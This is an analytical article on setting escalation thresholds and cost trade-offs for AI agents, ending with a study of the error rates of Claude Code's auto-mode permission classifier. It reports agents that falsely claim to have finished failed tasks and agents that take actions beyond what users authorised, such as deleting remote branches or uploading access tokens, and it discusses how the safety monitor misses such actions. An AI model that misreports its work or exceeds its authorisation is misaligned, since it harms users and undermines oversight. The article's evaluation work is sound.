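|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

All three models have since been superseded, so the exact gaps are out of date. But the gaps are so large that overconfidence is hard to dismiss as a quirk of small models. The low discrimination in the last column is a more serious problem for a firm. Rescaling GPT's estimates cut its expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but with so little discrimination, most of the rescaled estimates would fall near 35%, and an agent with a threshold of 75% or 95% would escalate nearly everything.

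In all three models, estimates that the agents made before starting, from the task description and the existing code, were slightly better at ranking successes above failures than estimates made after seeing the finished work, although the differences were within the noise. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent. In one task, the estimate rose from 45% before any work to 82% after the agent had seen the proposed change, which failed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently above the success rate, and similarly suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. It recommends using the numbers to rank cases and recalibrating them before treating them as probabilities.

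If a firm had automatically accepted every change rated 70% or higher, asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the change was correct would have cut the share of failures let through from 72% to 45%. It would also have raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. Asking for bugs lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount, which a firm could have done with a formula, but it lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more on failures than on successes. Agreement between different models was a poor safeguard. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

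An agent's willingness to act also depends on how the conversation is worded. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied the wording while holding the type of evidence fixed. With neutral evidence, an earlier confident statement by the assistant made Google's Gemma model abstain 31.9 points less often, and a user who insisted on a claim made OpenAI's gpt-oss abstain 41.3 points more often. The insisting user had also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may explain part of the rise, since the model might just have answered that it couldn't. Either way, a threshold measured with one prompt may not hold after someone edits the prompt.

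A single agent may need more than one correction to its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which an agent's confidence that it should call a tool and its confidence in its final answer were wrong in opposite directions. A firm using such an agent would need a separate correction and threshold for each.

### Where the costs belong

If a model can't be trusted to weigh the costs of its errors by default, a firm can build those costs into its training or apply them afterwards to its estimates. Engineers often choose to train the model with an asymmetric loss, a scoring formula that penalises the more costly error more heavily, and expect it to learn what matters to its users.

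Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this backfired in two applications: spotting diseases on chest X-rays and classifying everyday images. In six of their seven set-ups, they made errors on one class, such as pneumonia, count 99 times as much as errors on the others. In the seventh, they weighted each class more heavily the rarer it was. They compared this weighted training with ordinary training, after which they adjusted the estimated probabilities to reflect the same weights. With the 99-to-1 weights, an estimated probability q becomes

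99q / (99q + 1 − q).

A 5% chance of pneumonia becomes 84%. Adjusting after training gave a lower average loss than training with the weights in all seven set-ups, even though the loss was measured with those same weights. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia and ranged from 1.4% to 27% across the set-ups.

Under these weights, the formula gives an ideal output of 96% for a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 60% chance. Telling the two patients apart barely changes the loss, so training does little to teach the model the difference. The weights push the model towards the right choice for a given probability, but they weaken the training signal for estimating that probability.

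The benefit for actual decisions was smaller. The usefulness of the final classifications rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and by less than 1% for the everyday images, but did not improve for two other chest conditions. Autor and colleagues trained image classifiers, not language models, and used an extreme cost ratio. They also note that weighted training might work better where the early learning is very easy. Ordinary training without the later adjustment did clearly worse than weighted training, so the results don't support ignoring costs.

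DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got near-perfect decisions by including the costs in fine-tuning, but they didn't weight the errors. They put the cost ratio in each question and varied it across examples, and the model learned a procedure for using it. Their result therefore doesn't show that weighting errors is safe, and teaching a model this arithmetic is compatible with the X-ray result. In both experiments, the successful approach kept the probability separate from the costs.

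Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters only to answer factual questions correctly, then withheld answers whose confidence score fell below an adjustable threshold. They compared this with three methods that train the model itself to abstain. When all the methods answered the same share of questions, thresholding had a lower average error rate than the other three, by 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points.

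The outside threshold's 1.5-point lead over its strongest rival, TruthRL, is less solid. The threshold won 17 of 27 comparisons, and nearly all of its advantage came from one of the three models. The researchers' analysis of why TruthRL does well is more informative. TruthRL had a much lower error rate than the untrained model with an outside threshold, but when the threshold used a good confidence score, the two were equally good at picking which answers to withhold (about 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong in both). TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

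Training the decision into the model also made it hard to change. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and the share of questions it answered moved by less than five points in eight of nine settings. If a busy week doubled the burden of each escalation, a firm could adjust a threshold outside the model by changing one number, but retraining a model with a built-in threshold might have almost no effect. A separate threshold also needs maintenance, since accuracy training often degraded the model's own confidence signals and the researchers had to refit the scorer afterwards. They didn't test agents.

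The best argument for training is running cost. *EARS* (2026) estimates that checking 10 million queries a month with an outside model costs about $90,000, or $0.009 per query, while training abstention into the agent costs $3,293 once. Training saves a lot of money for a service that handles millions of cheap requests, but the refund desk would pay only $90 to check all 10,000 of its cases, the same as the cost of 18 escalations.

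### A separate score with a tested threshold

The confidence score can be a number the agent states, or it can come from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, from how much repeated answers disagree, or from a separate classifier. Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, built an assistant that decides whether a salesperson can commit to a price quote, and compared two of these sources. The expected calibration error was 0.016 for the probabilities the model assigned to its options and 0.125 for the confidence the same model stated in words.

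Liu and Du then picked the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong on cases that had played no part in building the system. In 1,512 simulated decisions, the assistant settled 38% by itself and passed 19.5% to the salesperson. Fixed pricing rules sent the rest to a manager. Of the decisions the assistant settled, 10.6% were wrong, just above the target.

Such an overshoot is common because the lowest threshold that meets a target on the held-out cases has often met it partly by luck. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured how often this happens across 47 combinations of scoring model and dataset, in tasks such as blocking harmful messages. They set six limits, from 5% to 50%, on the share of harmful items among those the system let through. The table shows how often the error rate on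 fresh test data exceeded the limit.

| How the threshold was set | Over the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a probability | 42% | 73 points |
| Choose the best threshold that met the limit on held-out cases | 52% | 9 points |
| Learn Then Test | 7.8% | 3.5 points |

Learn Then Test adds a safety margin. The firm fixes a list of thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest. For each, it counts the errors among the held-out cases on which the agent would act, and calculates the chance of seeing that few errors or fewer if the true error rate were at the limit. If that chance is 10% or less, the threshold passes and the firm tests the next one. It stops at the first failure and uses the loosest threshold that passed. If the assumptions hold, the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

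However, the method often finds no threshold it can approve. At a 5% limit, it approved one in only 10 of the 47 combinations. Even with no errors, a firm needs 45 accepted cases to certify a 5% limit and 230 to certify 1%. When the method approved no threshold, the system in Messoudi and Mansar's tests blocked everything, because they assumed that no person was available. At a refund desk, the equivalent would be to escalate everything.

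Their results also show that a supplier's claim of calibrated probabilities isn't enough, because calibration can vary between tasks. One scoring model, Jev, had a calibration error of 0.034 on one set of messages but 0.29 when it judged whether scientific papers were relevant to a search.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer a similar guarantee for any uncertainty score. For each threshold on a preset list, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, then choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is under the limit. Suppose a firm tests 20 thresholds, and one of them accepts 400 held-out cases with 8 errors, an observed error rate of 2%. At an overall 90% certainty, the simpler of the paper's two formulas gives a bound of 10.1%, and the exact one gives about 4.6%.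 With a 5% limit, the agent could act at this threshold only if the firm used the exact formula.

Anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem, not the printed algorithm. The theorem divides the allowed 10% risk of failure among the 20 thresholds, but the algorithm gives each one the full 10% and takes its candidate thresholds from the held-out data, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm.

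Both guarantees assume that the held-out cases and future cases come from the same source and that the model doesn't change. At a refund desk, these assumptions would fail if the firm changed its returns policy or upgraded its model, or if fraudsters learned which claims get through. The firm would then need a new held-out set. The guarantees also cover only the average error over all accepted cases, so an agent could meet a 5% limit overall while getting 15% of large refunds wrong.

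### Fixed rules by type of action

If the agent's confidence doesn't distinguish its correct decisions from its errors, or the firm has too few cases to test whether it does, the firm can still apply the act threshold to each type of action as a whole. The agent should always act on types where its error rate is below e/w and always escalate the rest.

Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of its refunds wrong, whatever their size, and can't tell which. A mistaken $30 refund costs $65, so acting costs $3.25 on average, less than the $5 cost of a review. A mistaken $1,030 refund costs $765, so acting costs $38.25 on average, more than a review. The agent should issue all the small refunds and escalate all the large ones.

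These rules also need data, especially for the most expensive mistakes. The break-even error rate is 7.7% for the small refunds and 0.65% for the large ones. To be 90% certain that the agent's error rate is below break-even, the firm would need 29 cases without an error for the small refunds and about 350 for the large ones. Until it has enough large-refund cases, escalating them is the safer default.

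A rule also catches only what its author foresaw. Liu and Du's pricing rules sent a manager every discount above 8% and every quote with a profit margin below 5%, and the model couldn't override them. But 49 of the test decisions were risky in ways that no rule covered, mostly because costs were about to rise. A system with only the rules caught none. Using its scores, the assistant sent 11 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15. It also sent the manager 90 cases that didn't need a manager's review.

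## Choosing the setting from test results

When an agent's decisions come with a score, a firm can run the agent at many settings, from very cautious to very bold. To choose one, the firm runs the agent on cases whose right answers it already knows, counts both kinds of error at each setting, and calculates what they cost.

### Running the test

Suppose the refund desk collects 1,900 past cases, of which 950 needed a person and 950 did not. The agent scores each case once, and the firm can then work out which cases the agent would have escalated at any setting without scoring them again. The table covers settings A, B and C from the accuracy comparison, and D, the setting that escalated 1,350 of the 10,000 cases.

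| Setting | Escalated, of the 950 that needed a person | Escalated, of the 950 that did not | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 5 | 20% | 0.5% |
| C | 475 | 25 | 50% | 2.6% |
| D | 760 | 95 | 80% | 10.0% |
| B | 855 | 100 | 90% | 10.5% |

Plotting recall against the false-positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the agent never escalates, and ends at the top right, where it escalates everything. A random guesser would follow the diagonal between those corners.

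The correct answers for the test cases have to come from somewhere other than the agent. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. It failed 71 of them and claimed success in 64 of those failures, so a firm that labelled its test cases from the agent's own reports would have missed most of the failures. The agent's claims of success were right 81% of the time overall, but only 41% of the time when it had taken more than 50 steps.

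The test set is built so that half of its cases need a person, because recall is hard to measure from only a few such cases. A random sample of 1,900 cases from the refund desk would contain only about 95 of them, and a measured recall of 90% would be uncertain by about six points either way. With 950 such cases, the uncertainty is about two points.

### Reweighting to the real base rate

The raw test counts would lead the firm to the wrong setting. On the 1,900 test cases, setting B escalates 955 and lets 95 wrongful actions through, which costs $14,275. Escalating all 1,900 costs only $9,500, so the firm would conclude that the agent should never act alone. But per 10,000 cases in production, B costs $12,250 and escalating everything costs $50,000.

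The test set has one harmless case for every case that needs a person, while the real desk has 19. To correct for this, the firm applies the two rates to the real numbers of cases. B misses 10% of the 500 real cases that need a person, resulting in 50 wrongful actions, and escalates 10.5% of the 9,500 others, resulting in 1,000 unnecessary escalations. B's precision is 90% on the test set and 31% on the real caseload.

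Drummond and Holte (2005) warn in *Cost Curves* that the share of positive cases in a test set often has little to do with the share in actual use. They cite a public dataset of DNA sequences in which half of the examples are positive, although the real ratio is about 1 to 20, very close to the refund desk's 1 to 19.

Reweighting corrects the proportions of the two halves of the test set, but the cases within each half may still be unrepresentative. If the testers filled the harder half with expired purchases, which are easy to spot, and included few stolen orders, the measured recall would be too high at any base rate.

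### Where the curve is steep enough

Moving along the curve towards more escalation has a cost and a benefit. If b is the base rate, raising the false-positive rate by a small amount adds that share of the harmless cases to the queue, at e each. Raising recall by a small amount prevents that share of the wrongful actions. Each one prevented saves w − e, since the firm still pays for the review. The two balance where the slope of the curve, which is the recall gained per point of false-positive rate, equals

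(e/(w − e)) × (1 − b)/b.

At the refund desk, the break-even slope is 5/95 × 95/5 = 1. Each additional point of false-positive rate adds 95 unnecessary escalations, which cost $475, and each additional point of recall prevents five wrongful actions, which saves $475. The agent should escalate more as long as each additional point of false-positive rate brings more than one point of recall.

| Step | Slope |
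|---|---|
| Never escalate to A | 38 |
| A to C | 14.3 |
| C to B | 5.1 |
| B to escalating everything | 0.11 |

Every step up to B is steeper than 1 and the last is far shallower, so B is the cheapest.

Setting D is missing from the table because no error costs could make it the cheapest. At D's false-positive rate of 10%, a straight line from C to B has a recall of 87%, while D's recall is only 80%. Provost and Fawcett prove the general result in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. They draw the tightest outward-bulging boundary around all the tested points, called the convex hull, and show that for any costs and base rate, some point on it has the lowest expected cost. A firm can therefore discard any setting, or any supplier's agent, that falls below the boundary before anyone has agreed on what each error costs.

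A firm can also reach any point on a straight edge of the boundary by applying the setting at one end to a random share of cases and the setting at the other end to the rest. This helps when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, a situation that Provost and Fawcett also analyse. Suppose the refund desk's reviewers can read 800 cases out of every 10,000. C would send them only 500, and B would send 1,450. Using B on a random 32% of cases and C on the rest fills the 800 places. It leaves about 187 wrongful actions at a total cost of about $22,700, compared with 250 and $27,500 under C alone. An intermediate threshold might do better, if the test includes one.

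A common shortcut is to pick the point where recall exceeds the false-positive rate by the most, but this is right only when the required slope is 1, as it is here. If 1% of cases needed a person, the required slope would be 5.2, and C would cost slightly less than B even though B has the larger gap.

### The same result as net benefit

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whom to treat on the strength of a test. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for it in 2006. The method compares tests by their net benefit:

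net benefit = recall × b − false-positive rate × (1 − b) × odds.

The odds are those at the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives that probability as L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy patient and P is the gain from treating a sick one. For the refund desk, L is the $5 cost of an unnecessary escalation and P is the $95 saved by a necessary one. The agent should therefore escalate when the chance that a case needs a person is at least 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, which is equivalent to its 95% threshold for acting.

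| Setting | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 |
| A | 0.010 |
| C | 0.024 |
| B | 0.040 |
| Escalate everything | 0 |

B's 0.040 means it is worth as much as an agent that caught about 400 of every 10,000 cases with no unnecessary escalations. Multiplying the unrounded figure by $95 and by 10,000 cases gives $37,750, the amount B saves compared with never escalating.

A firm can use net benefit before it has settled on dollar figures, because the calculation needs only the ratio between the two costs. Net benefit also settles comparisons that separate quality measures don't. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One had a 67% chance of scoring a sick patient above a healthy one, against 61% for the other, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit measures the effects of weaker ranking and miscalibration on one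 scale, because using a miscalibrated model at a given threshold leads to treating the wrong number of patients.

### Agreeing on a range of cost ratios

Few approvers will agree that a wrongful action costs exactly 20 times as much as an escalation, but they only need to judge whether that ratio, R, is above or below the break-even points between settings. The break-even ratio between two settings is the number of extra escalations divided by the number of wrongful actions they prevent. Moving from never escalating to A adds 150 escalations and prevents 100 wrongful actions, so A is cheaper when R is above 1.5. The break-even ratio is about 3.7 (1,300/350) for moving from A to B and 171 (8,550/50) for moving from B to escalating everything.

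| Cost ratio R | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Never escalate |
| 1.5 to 3.7 | A |
| 3.7 to 171 | B |
| Above 171 | Escalate everything |

If the firm has also tested C, C is cheapest at cost ratios between 2.3 and 4.75, and B's range starts at 4.75. At $5 per escalation, an approver who thinks a wrongful refund costs $25 and one who thinks it costs $800 should both choose B. The range of 15 to 26 from uncertainty about lost customers is also well inside B's range.

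The upper limit is uncertain because it depends on the 50 wrongful actions that B lets through, and the test isn't precise enough to distinguish 50 from 40 or 60. The limit could be anywhere from about 143 to 214.

If the possible ratios extend past the end of a range, the best setting is the one whose range contains their probability-weighted average. This is because a setting's cost rises in proportion to w, so its expected cost over several possible values of w equals its cost at their average. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90% chance that R is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 2,000, perhaps because a lawsuit is possible. The average is 218, so the agent should escalate everything, even though 20 is much more likely. Drummond and Holte endorse a similar weighting, which they credit to Adams and Hand.

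Provost and Fawcett worked the same kind of problem with a range of costs. In their example, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The required slope is between 0.2 and 0.5, and one classifier is best across that whole range. With a wider range of slopes, from 0.5 to 3, any of three classifiers could be best, so the firm would need to learn more about its costs before choosing.

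Cost curves show such ranges in a picture. Drummond and Holte, in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*, first proposed plotting cost directly, and *Cost Curves* develops the method. The horizontal axis combines the prices and the base rate into one number between 0 and 1:

b(w − e) / (b(w − e) + (1 − b)e).

The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of the worst possible. Each setting is a straight line, and the lowest line at any point is the cheapest setting there. The refund desk sits at 0.5, and B beats both never escalating and always escalating from 0.10 to 0.90. (Drummond and Holte use "operating point" for a position on the horizontal axis, meaning a combination of costs and base rate, and not for an agent's setting.)

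Plotting lines for the two simplest policies, which treat every case the same way, can expose a bad comparison. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a 1999 study by Domingos, which compared ways of training classifiers at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. On one dataset, at ratios of 5 and 10, the trained classifiers did worse than giving every case the same label. A table of costs for the trained classifiers alone would not have shown this.

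Medical researchers already report results over a range of thresholds. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* (2026) gives net benefit at threshold probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which correspond to cost ratios of 20, 10, 6.7 and 5. The researchers chose thresholds above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the level at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. The lower limit makes sense if doctors don't currently intervene for every patient, since that implies their threshold is above the average risk. For diabetes screening, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) uses a range of about 5% to 30%. It also notes that a model's recall at a given threshold doesn't show whether using the model is better than testing everyone or no one. The same is true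 of Setting B, which has a recall of 90%, but at a cost ratio of 200, escalating everything would cost less.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of escalations that were necessary, against recall. It looks very different from a ROC curve when few cases need a person, because precision depends on how common those cases are, while recall and the false-positive rate do not.

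| Base rate | B's recall | B's false-positive rate | B's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 10.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 90% | 10.5% | 8% |

B's point on the ROC curve is the same in all three rows, close to the ideal top-left corner. Someone looking only at that curve could easily miss that, at a 1% base rate, reviewers would read about 12 harmless cases for every one that mattered. The precision-recall curve makes this obvious if the firm draws it at the real base rate, but a curve drawn from the half-and-half test set would put precision at 90%.

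The ROC curve from a test applies at any base rate, and its slope shows which setting is cheapest. The precision-recall curve shows what share of the cases in the reviewers' queue will be real errors. It also gives a quick check on whether escalating is worthwhile, since a setting whose precision is below e/w (5% at the refund desk) costs more than never escalating. A setting with precision above e/w isn't necessarily the best one, because precision is an average over all escalations, some of which may not be worth making.

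Suppliers often report the area under the ROC curve, the discrimination measure used earlier. It averages over every setting, including those the firm would never use. Drummond and Holte quote Adams and Hand's objection that an average over all possible cost ratios is worthless when two curves cross and the firm knows which side of the crossing its costs lie on.

### Two agents tested in 2026

Kumar and colleagues tested an agent with a gate that checks whether a task is possible before work starts. Of the 361 tasks, 27 were impossible. The gate refused 20 of these and none of the possible ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 74%. Each impossible task that got through cost $0.369 to run, 2.8 times the $0.131 of a typical possible task, while a correct refusal cost $0.007.

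This gate made no false refusals, so it is better than no gate whatever the errors cost. Whether it should be stricter depends on what a miss costs. Catching one more impossible task would save about $0.36 in running costs. A false refusal that took $5 of someone's time would cancel out the saving from 14 catches, and only seven impossible tasks were left to catch. But in all seven the agent falsely claimed to have finished. If someone relied on that claim and lost $100, catching one would make up for about 20 false refusals. The 2.8 figure covers only computing costs, so a firm shouldn't use it as its cost ratio.

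The sample is also small. A recall of 20 out of 27 is consistent with a true rate from about 55% to 87%, and seeing no false refusals in about 330 possible tasks doesn't rule out a true rate of almost 1%.

Kumar and colleagues also built an alarm that watches the agent as it works, using signs such as repeated actions and phrases like "going in circles". They set it to three different limits on the false-alarm rate. The last column shows the break-even arithmetic for their results, assuming that a person who responds to an alarm always prevents the failure.

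| Limit on false alarms | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Cheapest when R is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 2.2 to 3.1 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 3.1 to 9.7 |

A 10% limit on false alarms is the cheapest of the three only if a failure costs two to three times as much as a review. If a failure costs more than 9.7 times as much, reviewing every run is cheaper than relying on the alarm, because about one run in five fails. The detection rates were three to five percentage points lower on fresh data. Every ratio in the table would also be higher if the rescuer sometimes failed. When the alarm called in a stronger model on a rerun of 70 failed tasks, the agent recovered only 23.

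In *AutoBuddy*, the agents opened 1,663 unneeded tasks, which count as false positives, across three runs of each of 17 models. About 60% were for requests that someone had already answered on an earlier day, 28% were for requests addressed to a colleague, and the rest had no request behind them. The models differed widely in how often they treated closed requests as open. Of the closed items each model listed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol treated 9% as still open, xAI's Grok 4.7 88%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 99%.

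The overall score doesn't reflect this problem. An approver would see little difference between Grok's score of 0.635 and GPT-5.5's 0.631, but Grok opened 74 unneeded tasks per run against 7.4 for GPT-5.5, and missed 7.0 of the 120 real tasks against 9.3. The unneeded tasks didn't lower the score because the simulation carried out only the tasks that matched a real one. A firm would be better off using Grok to find work only if a missed task cost at least nearly 30 times as much as an unneeded one. An unneeded task might cost little, such as a second copy of a report, or much more, such as a second payment of an invoice.

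Provost and Fawcett's method of discarding options before assigning costs to errors also works here. Only two of the 17 models could have the lowest total error cost at finding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 3.7 tasks per run and opened 6.7 unneeded ones, while GPT-6.1 Sol missed 1.3 and opened 12.6. Each of the other 15 made more of both errors than at least one of these two. GPT-6.1 Sol is the better choice if a missed task costs more than about 2.5 times as much as an unneeded one, although a difference of two or three tasks per run is small. GPT-6.1 Sol also stopped to ask, or reported itself blocked, on 41% of the tasks it found, compared with 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a firm would need to account for the cost of those escalations before choosing it.

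### What the approver's page should hold

The approver needs to know both error counts, the prices and their sources, the range over which the choice holds, and who bears each loss. For setting B, this fits on one page.

| Item | Setting B at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Wrongful actions per 10,000 cases | 50 |
| Unnecessary escalations per 10,000 cases | 1,000 |
| Reviewers' workload | 1,450 cases, or 145 hours |
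| Cost of a wrongful action | $100 (range $76 to $132); losses and repair time from records, lost customers estimated |
| Cost of an escalation | $5; review time measured, cost of delay estimated |
| Expected cost | $12,250, give or take $1,300 from the size of the test |
| Cost of never or always escalating | $50,000 each |
| B is the cheapest tested setting when | R is between 4.75 and 171, at a 5% base rate |
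| Who pays for a wrongful refund | The firm |
| Who pays for a wrongly refused refund | The firm and the customer, who loses $40 on average |

The page should state errors as counts per 10,000 cases, such as 50 wrongful actions, rather than as percentages. Those 50 are 10% of the cases that needed a person, 0.6% of the cases on which the agent acted alone and 0.5% of all cases, and an approver could easily mistake one percentage for another.

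The last two rows matter because the person approving the agent usually represents only one of the parties who bear the losses. An approver might accept a setting based on the firm's costs alone, then reject it after seeing how much of the loss falls on customers. If the firm has set a hard cap on some type of error, the page should also state the cap and how close the setting comes to it.

### When to choose again

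The best setting depends on the prices, the base rate and the agent's curve, and any of them can change after launch. Provost and Fawcett give the example of fraud detection, where costs shift with staffing and reimbursement and the amount of fraud changes every month. When prices or the base rate change, the firm doesn't need a new test. It calculates the new slope and finds the matching point on the curve it already has.

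If the refund desk's base rate doubles to 10%, perhaps because fraudsters have discovered it, B catches 900 cases, makes 947 unnecessary escalations and lets through 100 wrongful actions. Its cost rises from $12,250 to about $19,200. The required slope falls to 0.47, still well above the 0.11 slope of the step from B to escalating everything, so B remains the best setting. At the refund desk's prices, B is the cheapest of the tested settings for any base rate from about 1% to 32%. However, review time rises from 145 hours to 185, and a budget that assumes a cost of $12,250 will be about $7,000 short.

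A firm can often see the base rate change in the length of its queue. If recall and the false-positive rate have stayed the same,

base rate = (share escalated − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

At the original base rate of 5%, B escalates 14.5% of cases. If the escalation rate rises to 18.5%, the formula gives a base rate of 10%. The same rise could occur if the agent had started to escalate more harmless cases, but the firm can tell which happened from the reviewers' decisions. If the base rate had doubled, the share of escalations that were necessary would rise from 31% to 49%. If only the false-positive rate had risen, that share would fall to 24%.

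If the agent changes, the firm needs to test it again, because the old curve no longer describes it. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that plans the agent's work but kept their alarm's threshold fixed, the false-alarm rate tripled. A new prompt or returns policy can have a similar effect.

A fall in recall is harder to notice, because the missed cases never reach a reviewer. If the firm checked a random 500 of the cases in which B acted alone, it would expect to find about three wrongful actions at 90% recall and about six at 80%, a difference that could easily be chance. Rerunning the labelled test with recent cases added would show the drop much more clearly.

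## A published example: the permission checker in Claude Code

Anthropic has published both error rates for two settings of a system that decides when its coding agent may act. Readers can use those rates to calculate the cost ratio implied by Anthropic's choice of setting.

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer before most actions that change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these prompts and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier (a second language model), rather than the developer, allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

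The classifier doesn't review file reads, file searches, or edits inside the project folder, where a developer can inspect the changes later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through its two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same information, then blocks or releases the action.

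When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. It stops and hands over to the developer only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A miss (allowing a dangerous action) results in a wrongful action, while a false block (blocking a harmless one) takes the place of an unnecessary escalation.

### The error rates of the two stages

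Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-block rate measured on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic employees, and a miss rate measured on 52 real dangerous actions.

| Setting | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic runs both stages. The second stage checks only the actions the first has flagged, so it can release those but can't block any others. It therefore removes most of the false blocks but adds some misses.

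The 52 dangerous actions were "overeager", meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic's examples include deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction and uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The set is small because an action is only included if an agent attempts it in a real session and somebody notices.

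The classifier missed nine of the 52 dangerous actions, or 17%, which is consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. That is enough to show that misses are common, but 52 cases are too few to compare kinds of dangerous action or to detect a small improvement in the classifier. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody flagged afterwards, which may be the hardest to recognise. The 0.4% figure is much more precise, since it corresponds to about 40 blocks in 10,000 actions, but it describes the work of one company's employees.

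In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but no new wording did more good than harm. A version that saw only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

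### Why a false block is cheap

A false block in auto mode usually leads to one retry, which uses a little compute and adds a short delay but needs no human attention. Out of 200 harmless actions, the full pipeline would wrongly block about 0.8, and the first stage alone about 17.

Seventeen retries might be tolerable by themselves, but each false block also counts toward the limit of 20 blocks. With the first stage alone, about a quarter of sessions with 200 harmless actions would reach the limit and stop for the developer, assuming that false blocks occur independently. With both stages, reaching it through false blocks alone would take about 5,000 actions on average.

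### The cost ratio that the choice implies

The break-even ratio between the two settings depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Anthropic gives no figure for this, so the table shows 100,000 actions at two possible rates.

| | One action in 1,000 is dangerous | One in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, first stage alone | 8,492 | 8,499 |
| False blocks, both stages | 400 | 400 |
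| Misses, first stage alone | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| Misses, both stages | 17 | 1.7 |
| Extra false blocks per miss prevented | about 780 | about 7,800 |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the full pipeline is better only when a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit rises to about 7,800. These limits are uncertain because they are based on 52 cases. The second stage released about 10% of the dangerous actions, but the true share could be from 5% to 22%, which would put the first limit between about 370 and 1,600.

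Suppose a false block costs five cents. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the full pipeline is the right choice only when the average miss costs less than $39, or about an hour of staff time at the refund desk's rate. Restoring a deleted branch might cost less than that, but a mistaken change to a production database would cost far more. On these assumptions, the stricter first stage would be cheaper for many firms. The full pipeline is easier to justify if dangerous actions are rarer or a false block costs more than a retry.

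A false block probably does more harm, because it can lead the developer to turn off the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The strict setting, which uses the first stage alone, would miss 6.6% of dangerous actions for users who kept it on and all of them for users who switched to the mode that skips checks. If more than about 11% of the users who would have kept the milder setting on switched to that mode, the strict setting would let through more dangerous actions overall. Neither article reports how users react to more frequent blocks.

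The number of blocks also doesn't show how much good the classifier does. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 17% of the full pipeline's blocks stop a dangerous one. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that figure if a typical session sent about 26 harmless actions to the classifier.

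### People and the classifier on the same commands

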